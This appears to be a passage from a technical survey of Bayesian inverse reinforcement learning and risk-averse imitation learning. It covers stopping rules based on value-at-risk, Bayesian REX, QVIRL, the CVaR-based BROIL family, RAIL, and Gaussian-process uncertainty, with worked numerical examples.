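Most people would struggle to set ε in units of return. The ActiveVaR paper suggests dividing the loss by V*(s) to get a percentage, but this fails when returns are negative. In the earlier closed ring road example, the reward with a weight of 0.8 on avoiding the school gives the best route a return of −2.8 and the town route a loss of 4.0. The ratio is −143 per cent, which is below any positive threshold, so the robot would accept the bad route.

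Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first posted in 2022, divide by the gap between the best policy and one that acts at random:

normalised loss = (V*_R − V^π_R) / (V*_R − V^rand_R).

The normalised loss is 0 for the best policy and 1 for a random one, and it doesn't change if someone rescales the reward or adds a constant to it. If random driving had a return of −22.8 in the example, the town route's normalised loss would be 4.0/20, or 20 per cent.

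The robot receives one demonstration at a time and stops when the 0.95-VaR of its normalised loss is at most ε. (The formula for choosing which sorted loss to report is again one rank too low.) These values are averages over starting states, so the robot can stop while its policy still performs poorly from a rare starting state. ActiveVaR's rule is stricter because it depends on the worst starting state.

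Trinh and colleagues also propose stopping when the new policy improves on an existing one by a chosen percentage. Their formula divides by the existing policy's return, so it has the same problem with signs. If that return is −8 and the new policy's is −10, the formula gives a 25 per cent improvement, although the new policy is worse.

### How often the robot stopped correctly

Trinh and colleagues tested the normalised-loss rule on four simulated tasks: a grid world, a driving task, landing a spacecraft, and steering round a pit of lava. They compared it with two simpler rules. One stops when the policy has not changed for several demonstrations. The other sets aside one in every few demonstrations and stops when the policy matches all those set aside.

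A stop was correct if the true normalised loss was at most ε. The researchers combined wrong stops and missed stops into an F1 score, which is 1 when there are neither. In the two discrete tasks (the grid and driving), their rule scored close to 1 at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.5. Across all the tasks, it scored significantly higher than waiting for an unchanged policy, but not significantly higher than the held-out check. In the discrete tasks, it needed at least 25 per cent fewer demonstrations than the held-out check. Waiting for an unchanged policy took a median of 12 per cent fewer demonstrations than their rule in those tasks, but it often stopped on a bad policy.

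The rule still needed many demonstrations. The percentage-improvement version used about 67 per cent of all states in the discrete tasks and about six demonstrations in the continuous ones, and the normalised-loss version used similar amounts. Letting the robot choose queries by VaR cut the share of states by about 13 per cent in the discrete tasks. But older guarantees require far more demonstrations. Trinh and colleagues calculate that, for a threshold of 0.5, Abbeel and Ng's bound requires 64,963 and Syed and Schapire's requires 146,166.

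They also recruited 11 people on a university campus to teach a simulated robot the grid and driving tasks. Each participant used all three stopping rules without knowing which was running, then rated from 1 to 5 how well the final policy matched what they had wanted. The threshold for normalised loss was 0.3.

| Stopping rule | Grid: states demonstrated | Grid: rating | Driving: states demonstrated | Driving: rating |
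|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on normalised loss | 22% | 4.31 | 25% | 4.15 |
| Unchanged policy | 45% | 3.47 | 69% | 3.00 |
| Held-out demonstrations | 64% | 4.00 | 60% | 4.00 |

Differences in the number of demonstrations were statistically significant, but differences in ratings were not. People needed over 60 per cent fewer demonstrations than the simulated teachers at the same threshold. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because people chose informative examples, whereas the simulation picked states at random. The ratings are only indirect evidence that the robot stopped collecting demonstrations at the right time, since a participant could easily overlook a serious mistake in a rarely visited state.

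### Sampling rewards without planning

The rule has to draw a new set of rewards after every demonstration, and ordinary Bayesian IRL solves a planning problem for each proposed reward. That is feasible on a small grid, but not for a video game, where finding one good policy can take hours. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, removed the planning step by changing what the demonstrator provides. Their method, Bayesian REX, learns from rankings of whole demonstrations. If τ_i and τ_j are two runs, the probability that someone prefers τ_j is

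P(τ_j preferred) = exp(βR(τ_j)) / [exp(βR(τ_i)) + exp(βR(τ_j))],

where R(τ) is the total reward along the run and β expresses confidence in the rankings. This formula contains no Q-values, so the sampler never needs to know the best policy.

The rewards are again weighted sums of features, so the program adds up the features along each run only once. It stores these totals in a vector Φ_τ, and the run's total reward is w · Φ_τ for any weights w. In the ring road example, the totals are 10 minutes of driving and 6 near the school for the town route, and 14 and 0 for the detour. Suppose a passenger prefers the detour. With β = 1, the probability of that preference is 5 per cent under the reward that puts 0.9 of its weight on driving time, 73 per cent under equal weights, and 98 per cent under the reward that puts 0.8 on avoiding the school. Computing each probability takes two multiplications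 per route and no route planning.

Atari games have no ready-made list of features, so Brown and colleagues trained a neural network to compress recent screen images into 64 numbers. They trained it on several tasks at once, including predicting the next state, working out which action came between two states, estimating how far apart two moments were, reconstructing the image, and predicting which demonstration ranked higher. They then froze the network and sampled only the 64 weights on its outputs. With 66 ranked pairs, a laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes, not counting the time spent training the network. Ordinary Bayesian IRL would have needed more than ten hours on a graphics processor for a single sample.

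A few ranked runs contain less information than the same number of optimal demonstrations. In small grid worlds, the average policy loss was 1.779 with two ranked random runs and 0.044 with Bayesian IRL and two optimal demonstrations. With ten of each, the losses were almost equal, at 0.019 and 0.020.

For the Atari tests, Brown and colleagues used 12 mediocre demonstrations of each game. They hid the score from the learner, but used it to produce the rankings, so these were free of human error. They then trained a policy on the average of the sampled rewards. T-REX, an earlier method that learns a single reward from rankings, provides the comparison:

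| Game | Best demonstration | Bayesian REX | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 1,033 |

### Policies that exploit the learned reward

Bayesian REX also gives a quick risk estimate for any policy. The program runs the policy 100 times, averages the feature totals, and multiplies the averages by each set of sampled weights. The fifth percentile of the results is a lower bound on the policy's return. It is not a bound on policy loss, which would require finding the best achievable return under every sampled reward, the planning problem that Bayesian REX otherwise avoids.

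In the demonstrations, longer games tended to have higher scores, so a learned reward could easily give a little credit just for staying alive. To see whether a policy could exploit this, Brown and colleagues tested one that did nothing. In Beam Rider, it survived for 99,994 steps, until the emulator timed out.

| Game and policy | Average predicted return | Fifth percentile | Real score |
|---|---|---|---|
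| Beam Rider, weakest trained policy | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 |
| Beam Rider, strongest trained policy | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, doing nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, weakest trained policy | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Breakout, strongest trained policy | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout, doing nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout, optimised for the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |

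The trained policies here are checkpoints of a separate program that learned from the real score. In Beam Rider, doing nothing looks best by average return but not by the fifth percentile. The sampled rewards differ slightly in the value they assign to an idle step, and those differences add up over 100,000 steps.

Breakout shows the limits of this test. The policy with the lowest bound was by far the best player. It hit layers of bricks that no demonstration had reached, so the rankings gave little evidence about whether this was good. A low bound can therefore mean that a policy is unfamiliar rather than bad. A policy that did nothing also had a slightly higher bound than the weakest trained policy, which at least scored some points. When the researchers added one run from the best player and one from the do-nothing policy, correctly ranked, the best player's bound rose to 289.1 and the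 do-nothing policy's bound fell to −13.5.

In Seaquest, the bound failed completely. Doing nothing scored no points, but its return under the sampled rewards was high both on average and at the fifth percentile, which means that nearly all of them gave it a high return. Adding a ranked demonstration of a player doing nothing corrected this, but the researchers knew to add it only because they had the real score. Brown and colleagues state that their bounds are safe only if the features are good, the sampler has explored the posterior well, and the rankings are accurate.

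### Approximating the posterior with a network

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* removes the planning step without requiring rankings. Its method, QVIRL, trains a neural network to represent the posterior directly. For each state and action, the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the optimal Q-value, along with a short list of numbers. A kernel (a function that scores how similar two inputs are) uses these lists to determine how strongly any two Q-values vary together. Together, these outputs define a joint Gaussian distribution over all the Q-values.

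The method starts with Q-values because they make the reward easy to recover:

R(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ · E[max_a′ Q*(s′,a′)],

where s′ is the next state. Going from a reward to its Q-values means solving the whole decision problem, but going the other way takes one subtraction. The maximum of several Gaussian variables is not itself Gaussian, so QVIRL replaces it with a Gaussian approximation that Charles Clark published in 1961. Training then adjusts the network to make the demonstrated actions probable while keeping the resulting distribution over rewards close to the prior.

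The paper checks the accuracy of this approximation on 100 random 8×8 grids, each with five short demonstrations. It uses ValueWalk, the MCMC sampler from *Walking the Values*, as the reference. It also tests AVRIL, a fast variational method from 2021 that keeps only one estimate of each Q-value.

| Method | True reward inside the 90% interval | Score of the learned policy (random = 0, best = 100) |
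|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | −22.2 |

QVIRL's intervals are about as reliable as those of the sampler, ValueWalk, but its tails seem less accurate. A policy optimised for the worst 10 per cent of rewards had a return of 49.7 in those cases with QVIRL and 62.1 with ValueWalk. This matters for a stopping rule that uses the 0.95-VaR, which depends on the tail.

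The paper describes variational inference as much faster than MCMC but includes no timing comparison between QVIRL and ValueWalk. Most training runs took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core, while Space Invaders took about seven hours on a graphics processor. QVIRL scored 701 on Space Invaders, compared with 740 for IQ-Learn, a strong method that has no reward posterior. The paper calls QVIRL the first Bayesian IRL method to train from raw pixels. The earlier Bayesian REX also started from Atari images, but it froze its features before sampling and needed rankings of the demonstrations.

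QVIRL can also supply the posterior for ActiveVaR. Over ten runs in a simulated spacecraft landing task, choosing queries this way gave much better policies than choosing them at random.

A small grid in the paper shows how the posterior can affect a decision. The learner knows the reward of every tile except one, and its prior for that tile's reward has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. A single demonstration avoids the tile, but the demonstrator had reason to take that route whether or not the tile was bad. From the bottom right corner, the learner can cut through the unknown tile or go round it. If the learner uses the average reward, the shortcut has a Q-value of 8.0 and the detour 5.2, so the learner takes the shortcut. If the learner subtracts two standard deviations from each reward, the shortcut's value falls to 2.7, and the learner takes the detour.

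### Stopping too early

All these stopping rules assume that the posterior is about as uncertain as it should be. To see what happens when it isn't, suppose a robot is choosing between two rewards that start out equally likely and favour opposite turns at a series of similar junctions. At each junction, the Q-values of the two turns differ by 1. Acting on the wrong reward would produce a loss above ε, so the robot stops asking for demonstrations when one reward reaches 95 per cent probability. Under the Boltzmann model, each observed turn multiplies the odds by e^c.

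If the driver behaves as if c = 1, she turns the right way 73 per cent of the time. A robot that correctly assumes c = 1 stops once one direction leads by three turns, which takes about six turns on average. It picks the wrong reward 4.7 per cent of the time, within the 5 per cent that the 95 per cent threshold allows. A robot that assumes c = 5 stops after the first turn, before later turns could correct it. It reports 99.3 per cent confidence but is wrong 27 per cent of the time.

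Trinh and colleagues measured something close to this by replacing some of the optimal demonstrations with suboptimal ones. Wrong stops stayed below 5 per cent until about 20 per cent of demonstrations were suboptimal, and overall accuracy stayed above 95 per cent until about 30 per cent were. They describe the method as decently robust, and the participants in their user study were within that range, making suboptimal choices 14 per cent of the time in the grid and 8 per cent in driving. But the number of demonstrations the robot requested showed no clear trend as noise increased, although it did request more when the demonstrations were correct but redundant or ambiguous. The rule therefore seems much better at detecting missing information than misleading information.

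Overconfidence can also lead a learner to choose worse queries. In the QVIRL paper's grid tests, a learner using AVRIL's posterior stopped improving after ten queries, while QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk. These runs had a fixed budget of 30 queries, so they do not show when a VaR threshold would have stopped the querying, but a posterior that is too narrow would tend to meet such a threshold early.

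Even when the posterior is right, repeated checking adds a smaller risk, because each check has up to a 5 per cent chance of underestimating the VaR through sampling error. Over 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one underestimate could reach 64 per cent. An underestimate causes an early stop only when the VaR is close to ε, and drawing more samples reduces the error.

A wrong value of c needs a different remedy. The QVIRL paper trained its method with both correct and incorrect values and found that, with few demonstrations, it worked best to assume the expert was less reliable than they really were. Overestimating the expert's reliability was generally worse than slightly underestimating it, which agrees with Brown and Niekum's results. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the robot first estimate how reliable the expert is, before any demonstrations count towards the decision to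 stop.

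## Choosing a policy that limits the worst outcomes

A robot can respond to a high risk estimate by asking for more demonstrations, but if nobody is available to give them, it has to act on its current reward posterior. Bayesian REX trained its Atari policies on the average of the sampled rewards, which ignores how badly a policy might do under any one of them. An alternative is to choose a policy that does tolerably well under nearly all the sampled rewards, even if its average return is lower. This requires a measure of bad outcomes that a planner can optimise, and value-at-risk (VaR) is poorly suited to optimisation.

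### What value-at-risk leaves out

Suppose a policy has ten equally likely losses: eight 0s, a 1 and a 9. Nine of the ten are at most 1, so the 0.9-VaR is 1, however large the biggest loss is. *Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst 1 − α share of cases. The worst tenth here is the single loss of 9, so the 0.9-CVaR is 9, and it would rise if that loss were larger.

A common shortcut is to average all the losses at or above the VaR. This is correct for continuous distributions, but here it would average the 1 and the 9 and give 5. A sampled reward posterior is a finite list, so Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use a definition by Rockafellar and Uryasev that works for any distribution. For a loss L, it is

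CVaR_α = min over σ of { σ + E[max(0, L − σ)] / (1 − α) }.

At σ = 1, only one loss exceeds σ, by 8, so the result is 1 + (0.1 × 8)/0.1 = 9. Any σ between 1 and 9 gives the same result, and values outside that range give a higher one.

CVaR is also much easier to optimise than VaR. It leads to a convex problem, which standard solvers handle well. Finding the policy with the best VaR is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently on every large problem.

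### Trading average return against the tail

Brown, Niekum and Petrik's method, BROIL, applies CVaR to returns, where low values are the bad ones. The CVaR is then the average over the worst 1 − α share of the reward posterior. BROIL chooses the policy π that maximises

λ · E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α[ψ(π, R)],

where ψ(π, R) measures how well the policy does under the reward R, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the planner maximises the average and ignores risk. At λ = 0, only the tail counts.

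For example, suppose policy A has a return of 10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1, depending on which reward is the true one. Policy B always has a return of 3. A has the better average, 4 against 3. If the CVaR covers the worst 10 per cent, A scores

4λ − 50(1 − λ) = 54λ − 50,

while B scores 3 for every λ. A therefore wins only if λ exceeds 53/54, or about 0.981. A manager who sets λ to 0.95, thinking that this puts nearly all the weight on average performance, will get policy B.

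The parameter λ sets how much average return BROIL will give up for each unit of improvement in the tail. This limit is (1 − λ)/λ, which is 1 at λ = 0.5 and 1/53 at λ = 53/54. Switching from A to B gives up 1 unit of average return and improves the tail by 53, so BROIL chooses B whenever λ is below 53/54. The choice of α also affects which policy BROIL chooses. If the CVaR covers the worst half of the posterior, A's tail averages only −2, and BROIL chooses A once λ exceeds 5/6.

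### The linear program

To find the best policy, BROIL describes it by how often it takes each action in each state. Let u(s,a) be the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. The return under a sampled reward R_i is then the sum of u(s,a)R_i(s,a) over all states and actions, which is linear in u. Not every list of non-negative numbers corresponds to a policy, because the visits to a state have to come from somewhere. They must satisfy

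Σ_a u(s,a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s|s′,a′) u(s′,a′)

for every state s, where p₀(s) is the probability of starting there.

The CVaR formula contains a maximum, which is not linear. BROIL replaces it with an extra variable z_i for each reward, representing how far the policy's return falls short of σ. If p_i is the probability of R_i, the full problem is to choose u, σ and z to maximise

λ Σ p_i ψ_i + (1 − λ) [σ − Σ p_i z_i / (1 − α)],

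subject to z_i ≥ σ − ψ_i, z_i ≥ 0, u(s,a) ≥ 0 and the condition on visits. (The paper's appendix prints a plus sign before the sum of the z_i, which would let the objective grow without limit.) Dividing u(s,a) by the total for state s gives the probability of action a there.

Brown and colleagues solved this program on a laptop for a grid of 3,600 states in about two minutes on average, not counting the time to sample the rewards. The program requires a finite list of states and actions and exact transition probabilities.

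### Absolute return or regret

BROIL comes in two versions. In the absolute version, ψ is the policy's return. In the regret version, ψ is the policy's return minus the demonstrator's under the same reward, with the demonstrator's feature counts estimated from the recordings. (Policy loss, by contrast, compares a policy with the best one.)

The two can favour different routes when the delivery car's ring road closes. Suppose the recorded drives took 10 minutes and passed no school, and that the three rewards from the earlier example are equally likely:

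| Weights on driving time and on time near the school | Town: return | Detour: return | Town: return minus demonstrator's | Detour: return minus demonstrator's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | −9.6 | −12.6 | −0.6 | −3.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | −8.0 | −7.0 | −3.0 | −2.0 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | −6.8 | −2.8 | −4.8 | −0.8 |

If the CVaR covers the worst third and λ = 0, each route's score is the lowest number in its column. The town scores best in the absolute version (−9.6 against −12.6), and the detour scores best in the regret version (−3.6 against −4.8). Under the reward in the first row, every route has a low return because driving itself is penalized so heavily, and this penalty dominates the absolute scores. Subtracting the demonstrator's return removes the part of the penalty that the demonstrator also incurred, which leaves mostly the risk of doing things the demonstrator didn't do, such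 as driving past a school.

The same difference appeared in one of Brown and colleagues' experiments, which used a small grid with white and red cells of unknown cost and an exit in one corner. The single demonstration reached the exit through white cells only. It did not show what to do from the top right corner, where the shortest way out crosses red. With 2,000 sampled rewards, α = 0.95 and λ = 0, the regret version avoided red completely. The absolute version took a shortcut through one red cell, because white cells were probably costly too and the long way round crosses many of them. As λ increased, the regret version also began to take shortcuts.

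### What the experiments show about hedging

The other BROIL experiment used only a prior over costs, with no demonstrations. A factory machine ages through four states, and in each state the operator can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing is cheaper on average but carries a small chance of a very large cost, and that cost grows as the machine ages. With λ = 1, the policy never replaced parts. With λ = 0 and α = 0.99, it always replaced them in the oldest state and sometimes in the two middle states. Brown and colleagues report that intermediate values of λ greatly improved CVaR while lowering average return only a little.

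With 2,000 sampled rewards and α = 0.99, this CVaR depends on only the 20 worst. The planner also optimised the policy on the same 2,000 samples, so its estimate of the CVaR will tend to be too favourable. Evaluating the finished policy on fresh samples would be a fairer test.

Repairing only "sometimes" hedges across rewards, but individual runs can still go badly. Suppose one action returns 10 if the first of two rewards is the true one and −10 if the second is, and another action does the reverse. Tossing a coin between them gives an expected return of 0 under both rewards, so the CVaR improves from −10 to 0. But every run still returns either 10 or −10. The CVaR misses this because BROIL, like Brown and Niekum's bound, averages over runs before it measures the worst cases.

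### Comparison with the worst possible reward

Before BROIL, most cautious IRL methods were *maximin*: they chose the policy whose return is best under the worst reward they allow. Brown and colleagues compared BROIL with one of these, LPAL, which Syed, Bowling and Schapire introduced in 2008. LPAL searches for the policy π that maximises

min over w of w · (μ(π) − μ_E),

where μ(π) and μ_E are the feature counts of the policy and the demonstrator. The original method assumes that the designers know which features are good and which are bad. Brown and colleagues dropped this assumption and allowed any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The worst case is then minus the largest gap between the two sets of counts, the same gap as in the worst-case feature-count bound. Copying the demonstrator's counts exactly is the best that this version of LPAL can do, whereas the original could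 sometimes beat the demonstrator.

In the grid with red cells, LPAL avoided red, but it is also designed to match the demonstration's feature counts, so it behaved very randomly and did not always reach the exit quickly. Maximum-entropy IRL, which ignores risk, sometimes moved away from the exit. Both versions of BROIL clearly outperformed these two methods across the sampled rewards. However, BROIL optimised its policies on the same posterior that supplied the rewards used for scoring, so the result shows that the optimisation works, but not that the posterior accurately represented what a demonstrator wants.

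### Extending BROIL to robots and games

The linear program cannot handle a robot arm with continuous joint angles and unknown dynamics. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, replaced it with a policy gradient, a standard way to train neural networks by trial and error. Their method, PG-BROIL, repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
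2. Score the same runs under every sampled reward, which gives an estimated return v_i for each.
3. Find σ by trying each v_i in the CVaR formula and keeping the best.
4. Make actions more likely if they did better than expected, giving each reward R_i a weight of p_i · λ, plus p_i · (1 − λ)/(1 − α) if v_i ≤ σ.

Training therefore concentrates on the rewards under which the current policy does badly. With α = 0.95 and λ = 0.8, a reward in the tail has a multiplier of 4.8 and any other reward has a multiplier of 0.8, so tail rewards have six times the influence even at this fairly high λ. Evaluating many rewards adds computation but requires no extra runs.

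In a navigation task with a known prior, a robot could cross grey ground or go round it. The grey ground was worth +5 on average, but it had a 5 per cent chance of being worth −500. The robot drove straight through when λ was high and almost always went round when it was low. At λ = 0, training became unstable, and the resulting policy was worse than the one for λ = 0.2 on both average return and CVaR. Javed and colleagues suspect the cause is the abrupt change in a reward's weight when it enters or leaves the tail. But they also tried a smooth measure of risk on a cart-and-pole task and got similar results, so the explanation remains uncertain.

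They then tested the method with posteriors learned from ranked demonstrations. In TrashBot, a simulated robot collects rubbish in a white area and should avoid the grey border. The learner received three ranked pairs of demonstrations, recorded by one of the researchers. In Reacher, a robot arm learned from five ranked pairs. During testing, a region of unknown value sometimes lay between the arm and its target, and none of the demonstrations had entered that region.

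| Method | TrashBot: rubbish collected | TrashBot: steps in grey area | Reacher: steps in unknown region | Reacher: steps at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| RAIL | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Single most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Bayesian REX | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

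GAIL and RAIL, which the next part explains, imitate behaviour without a reward posterior. Bayesian REX is the most useful comparison because it uses the same kind of posterior as PG-BROIL and optimises the average reward, as PG-BROIL does at λ = 1. In TrashBot, the better demonstrations spent more time in the white area, so the average reward gave about as much credit for being there as for picking up rubbish. Bayesian REX's robot could get most of its reward by staying there. But many of the sampled rewards gave white a negative weight, so staying there did badly in the tail, and only collecting rubbish did well under all the sampled rewards. PG-BROIL's caution also improved average performance in this task.

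The Reacher result is less clear. PG-BROIL spent far less time in the unknown region. It also spent more time at the target (102.0 against 94.5), but that difference is small compared with the standard deviations of 60 to 70, and there were only three training runs. In an Atari boxing game with three ranked pairs, PG-BROIL averaged 23.9, and no other method scored above 1.7.

These results used λ values of 0.8 for TrashBot, 0.15 for Reacher and 0.3 for boxing. Javed and colleagues describe the TrashBot and boxing values as the best they found. If they judged this by the true score, PG-BROIL had information that an imitation learner wouldn't have, and the comparison makes it look better than it is.

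### Risk from run to run

CVaR can also address a different risk, that some runs of a policy go worse than others even when the cost of every action is known. *RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017) applies it to generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), where a network called the discriminator learns to tell the policy's state-action pairs from the expert's, and the policy learns to make them indistinguishable. The discriminator's output acts as the policy's cost. RAIL adds a multiple of the CVaR of a run's total cost to the training objective, so training puts extra weight on the runs that look least like the expert's.

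Santara and colleagues tested both methods on five simulated bodies. The table gives the average cost over the worst 10 per cent of runs, using the simulator's true cost, where lower is better:

| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6.34 | 13.25 | 9.41 |
| Hopper | −2,675 | −1,348 | −3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | −3,357 | −2,221 | −2,946 |
| Walker | −2,311 | −3,359 | −3,940 |
| Humanoid | −4,591 | −1,299 | −4,640 |

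RAIL beat GAIL on every task and the expert on three. But each figure comes from 50 runs and averages only the worst five, so one fall can change it a lot. Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, also dispute the GAIL baseline. They used the same GAIL code and did not see such poor results in the worst runs. They say this is unsurprising because these simulators are deterministic and the policy is the only source of randomness. In their own tests, they added noise to the rewards. They also point out that a gradient in the RAIL paper appears to be wrong.

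Lacotte and colleagues also object to RAIL's objective, because it compares the learner's tail with the expert's average behaviour, and an expert may take some risks for good reasons. Their method, RS-GAIL, aims for the lowest average cost among policies whose CVaR is no worse than the expert's. They prove that copying average behaviour closely isn't enough to achieve this. If the learner's and expert's average state-action visits differ by δ, their CVaRs over the worst 5 per cent of runs can differ by at least 20δ. Suppose the expert never speeds, while the learner speeds for the whole journey on one trip in twenty. Their behaviour differs only 5 per cent of the time on average, but all of the time in the worst 5 per cent of trips.

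RAIL and RS-GAIL limit aleatoric risk, which here means the risk of bad runs under one cost function at a time. BROIL limits the risk that a policy does badly under some plausible reward function, which arises because the learner doesn't know exactly what the demonstrator wanted. No method described here limits both risks. RAIL's poor TrashBot result fits this distinction, since making runs more consistent doesn't help determine whether the robot should collect rubbish or sit in the white area. BROIL, however, can accept a policy that crashes occasionally if its average return is good under every reward.

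### Rewards that vary

A reward may itself be random. For example, a street that is usually clear may be blocked for half an hour on some days, so the reward for turning onto it varies from day to day. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026; first posted in October 2025) infers a probability distribution for the reward of each action in each state. Ordinary Bayesian IRL treats the reward as unknown but fixed.

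Standard IRL looks for a reward under which the expert's average return is at least as high as the learner's. Wu, Zhao and Wu use a stronger condition, which economists call first-order stochastic dominance. It requires that the expert's return be no more likely than the learner's to fall below any given threshold. Training alternates between adjusting the reward distribution to reduce violations of the dominance condition and improving the policy's CVaR, by default over the worst 5 per cent of returns.

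In a small grid, the expert could choose between a goal with a reliable reward and one with a variable reward, and went to the reliable one in nine of ten demonstrations. The method found both goals and the extra variance at the second, which a Bayesian IRL baseline missed. Wu and colleagues then tested simulated robots whose true rewards included rare penalties, using ten demonstrations from risk-averse experts. Their policy's average return was 3,469 on HalfCheetah, against 2,828 for behavioural cloning and 3,540 for the expert. On Hopper, the figures were 886, 346 and 892. These are averages, so they don't directly show how well the method limits bad runs.

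The inferred variance also depends on an assumption about how much the expert dislikes risk. Someone who avoids a goal because its reward varies behaves exactly like someone who avoids it because its average reward is low, so the method needs this assumption to tell them apart. Wu and colleagues found that the choice of risk measure made little difference as long as it was not too far from the expert's real preference. They do not claim that the method recovers a unique reward, and they leave learning the risk measure from demonstrations to future work.

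### How much caution, and who decides

The main objection to this caution is that almost any action could be dangerous under some reward. A vacuum cleaner that has never seen red flooring might avoid it in case it is lava, and a self-driving car might never merge onto a busy motorway. Brown and colleagues use similar examples to argue against maximin methods and against setting λ to 0. They reply that BROIL weighs each reward by its probability and that λ makes the trade-off explicit. A hospital can choose a low λ, while the owner of an office vacuum cleaner can choose a high one.

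This is a good answer to the objection that robust methods must be too cautious. But it leaves open which λ to use, and the research offers little evidence on that. Santara and colleagues chose their weight on CVaR by a coarse search, and the chosen values ranged from 0.25 to 0.75 across five tasks. Lacotte and colleagues used a grid search. A search needs a way to score the results, but in a real imitation task the true reward is unknown.

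Demonstrations also cannot settle how cautious a system should be when it is unsure what the demonstrator wants. Lacotte and colleagues cite work by Singh and others, who infer a person's attitude to risk from how she acts. A driver who avoids icy roads shows how much she dislikes uncertain journeys, but she has never had to drive while unsure of her own wishes, so her choices don't show how cautious a car should be when it is unsure of them.

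So a person has to choose, but it is a bad idea to ask them only for a value of λ. In the example with policies A and B, few people would guess that λ = 0.98 selects B. It would be better to compute the best policy for several values of λ and show people each policy's average return, CVaR and behaviour, as Brown and colleagues do for the factory machine. The owner of a delivery car gains most from a higher average return, while pedestrians bear much of the tail risk, so arguably the owner should not choose alone. Even a well-chosen λ protects people only against rewards that the posterior includes, and Brown and colleagues state that BROIL does not guarantee safety.

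## Measuring unfamiliar situations with kernels

A policy that only copies actions has no reward posterior to represent its uncertainty. Detecting when covariate shift has led it to an unfamiliar state requires a measure of how far that state is from the recorded ones. Kernels provide such a measure, and they suit tasks with few sensor readings and few demonstrations, such as guiding a robot arm.

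### Predicting an action and its uncertainty

A kernel k(x, x′) scores how similar two inputs are, and a common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²),

which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width ℓ determines how quickly it falls.

*Gaussian process regression* uses a kernel to predict the action in a new state. It assumes that each state has one right action, and that a recorded action is the right one plus random noise of variance σ². Before seeing any data, it gives the right actions at any set of states a joint Gaussian distribution with mean 0, and the kernel supplies their covariances. Similar states therefore probably call for similar actions. After n demonstrations, the prediction for a state x has

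mean(x) = k_xᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y,

variance(x) = k(x, x) − k_xᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k_x.

Here y lists the recorded actions, K contains the similarity between every pair of recorded states, k_x contains the similarities between x and each recorded state, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the recorded actions. Recorded states near x reduce the variance below its value before any data.

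Suppose the delivery car's state is a single number x, and its action is a steering command, with +1 for left and −1 for right. The kernel has width 1, the noise variance is 0.01, and the only demonstration is a driver steering +1 at x = 0. The mean is then k(x, 0)/1.01 and the variance is 1 − k(x, 0)²/1.01:

| State x | Similarity to x = 0 | Mean action | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
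| 1 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

At x = 3, the model has fallen back on what it assumed before the demonstration. Its mean action there is to steer almost straight ahead, which is harmless on a straight road but not on a bend, so a controller has to look at the variance too. (If the output is the next state instead of an action, the same formulas give a dynamics model.)

### Why disagreement makes the model surer

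If a second driver reaches x = 0 and steers −1, passing the parked lorry on the other side, the mean becomes 0, which steers into the lorry. The variance also halves to about 0.005, which indicates greater confidence even though the predicted action is worse.

The variance formula doesn't contain y, so the result would be the same if both drivers had steered +1. The model assumes there is one right action at x = 0, so it treats the two recordings as measurements of that action, and averaging two measurements halves the variance whatever their values are. Under the same assumption, the recordings should differ by about 0.14, but they differ by 2.

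An engineer would catch this by refitting the noise to the data. With the kernel fixed, the noise variance that makes the two recordings most probable is about 1.4, which raises the variance at x = 0 to 0.41. But the model assumes the same noise everywhere, including on bends where all the drivers agree. Some Gaussian processes let the noise vary with the state. Silvério, Huang and colleagues point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Imitation Learning using Kernelized Movement Primitives* (2019) that these need two Gaussian processes for every output and don't easily capture how the outputs vary together.

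### Kernelized movement primitives

Silvério and colleagues wanted one model that reports both how much the demonstrations vary and how far away they are. They start by fitting a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as several overlapping Gaussian clouds. From this they derive N reference points, each with an average output and a covariance that records how much the demonstrations varied there. This step is known as Gaussian mixture regression. For a single output, the *kernelized movement primitive* (KMP) then predicts

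mean(x) = k_xᵀ (K + λ₁Σ)⁻¹ μ,

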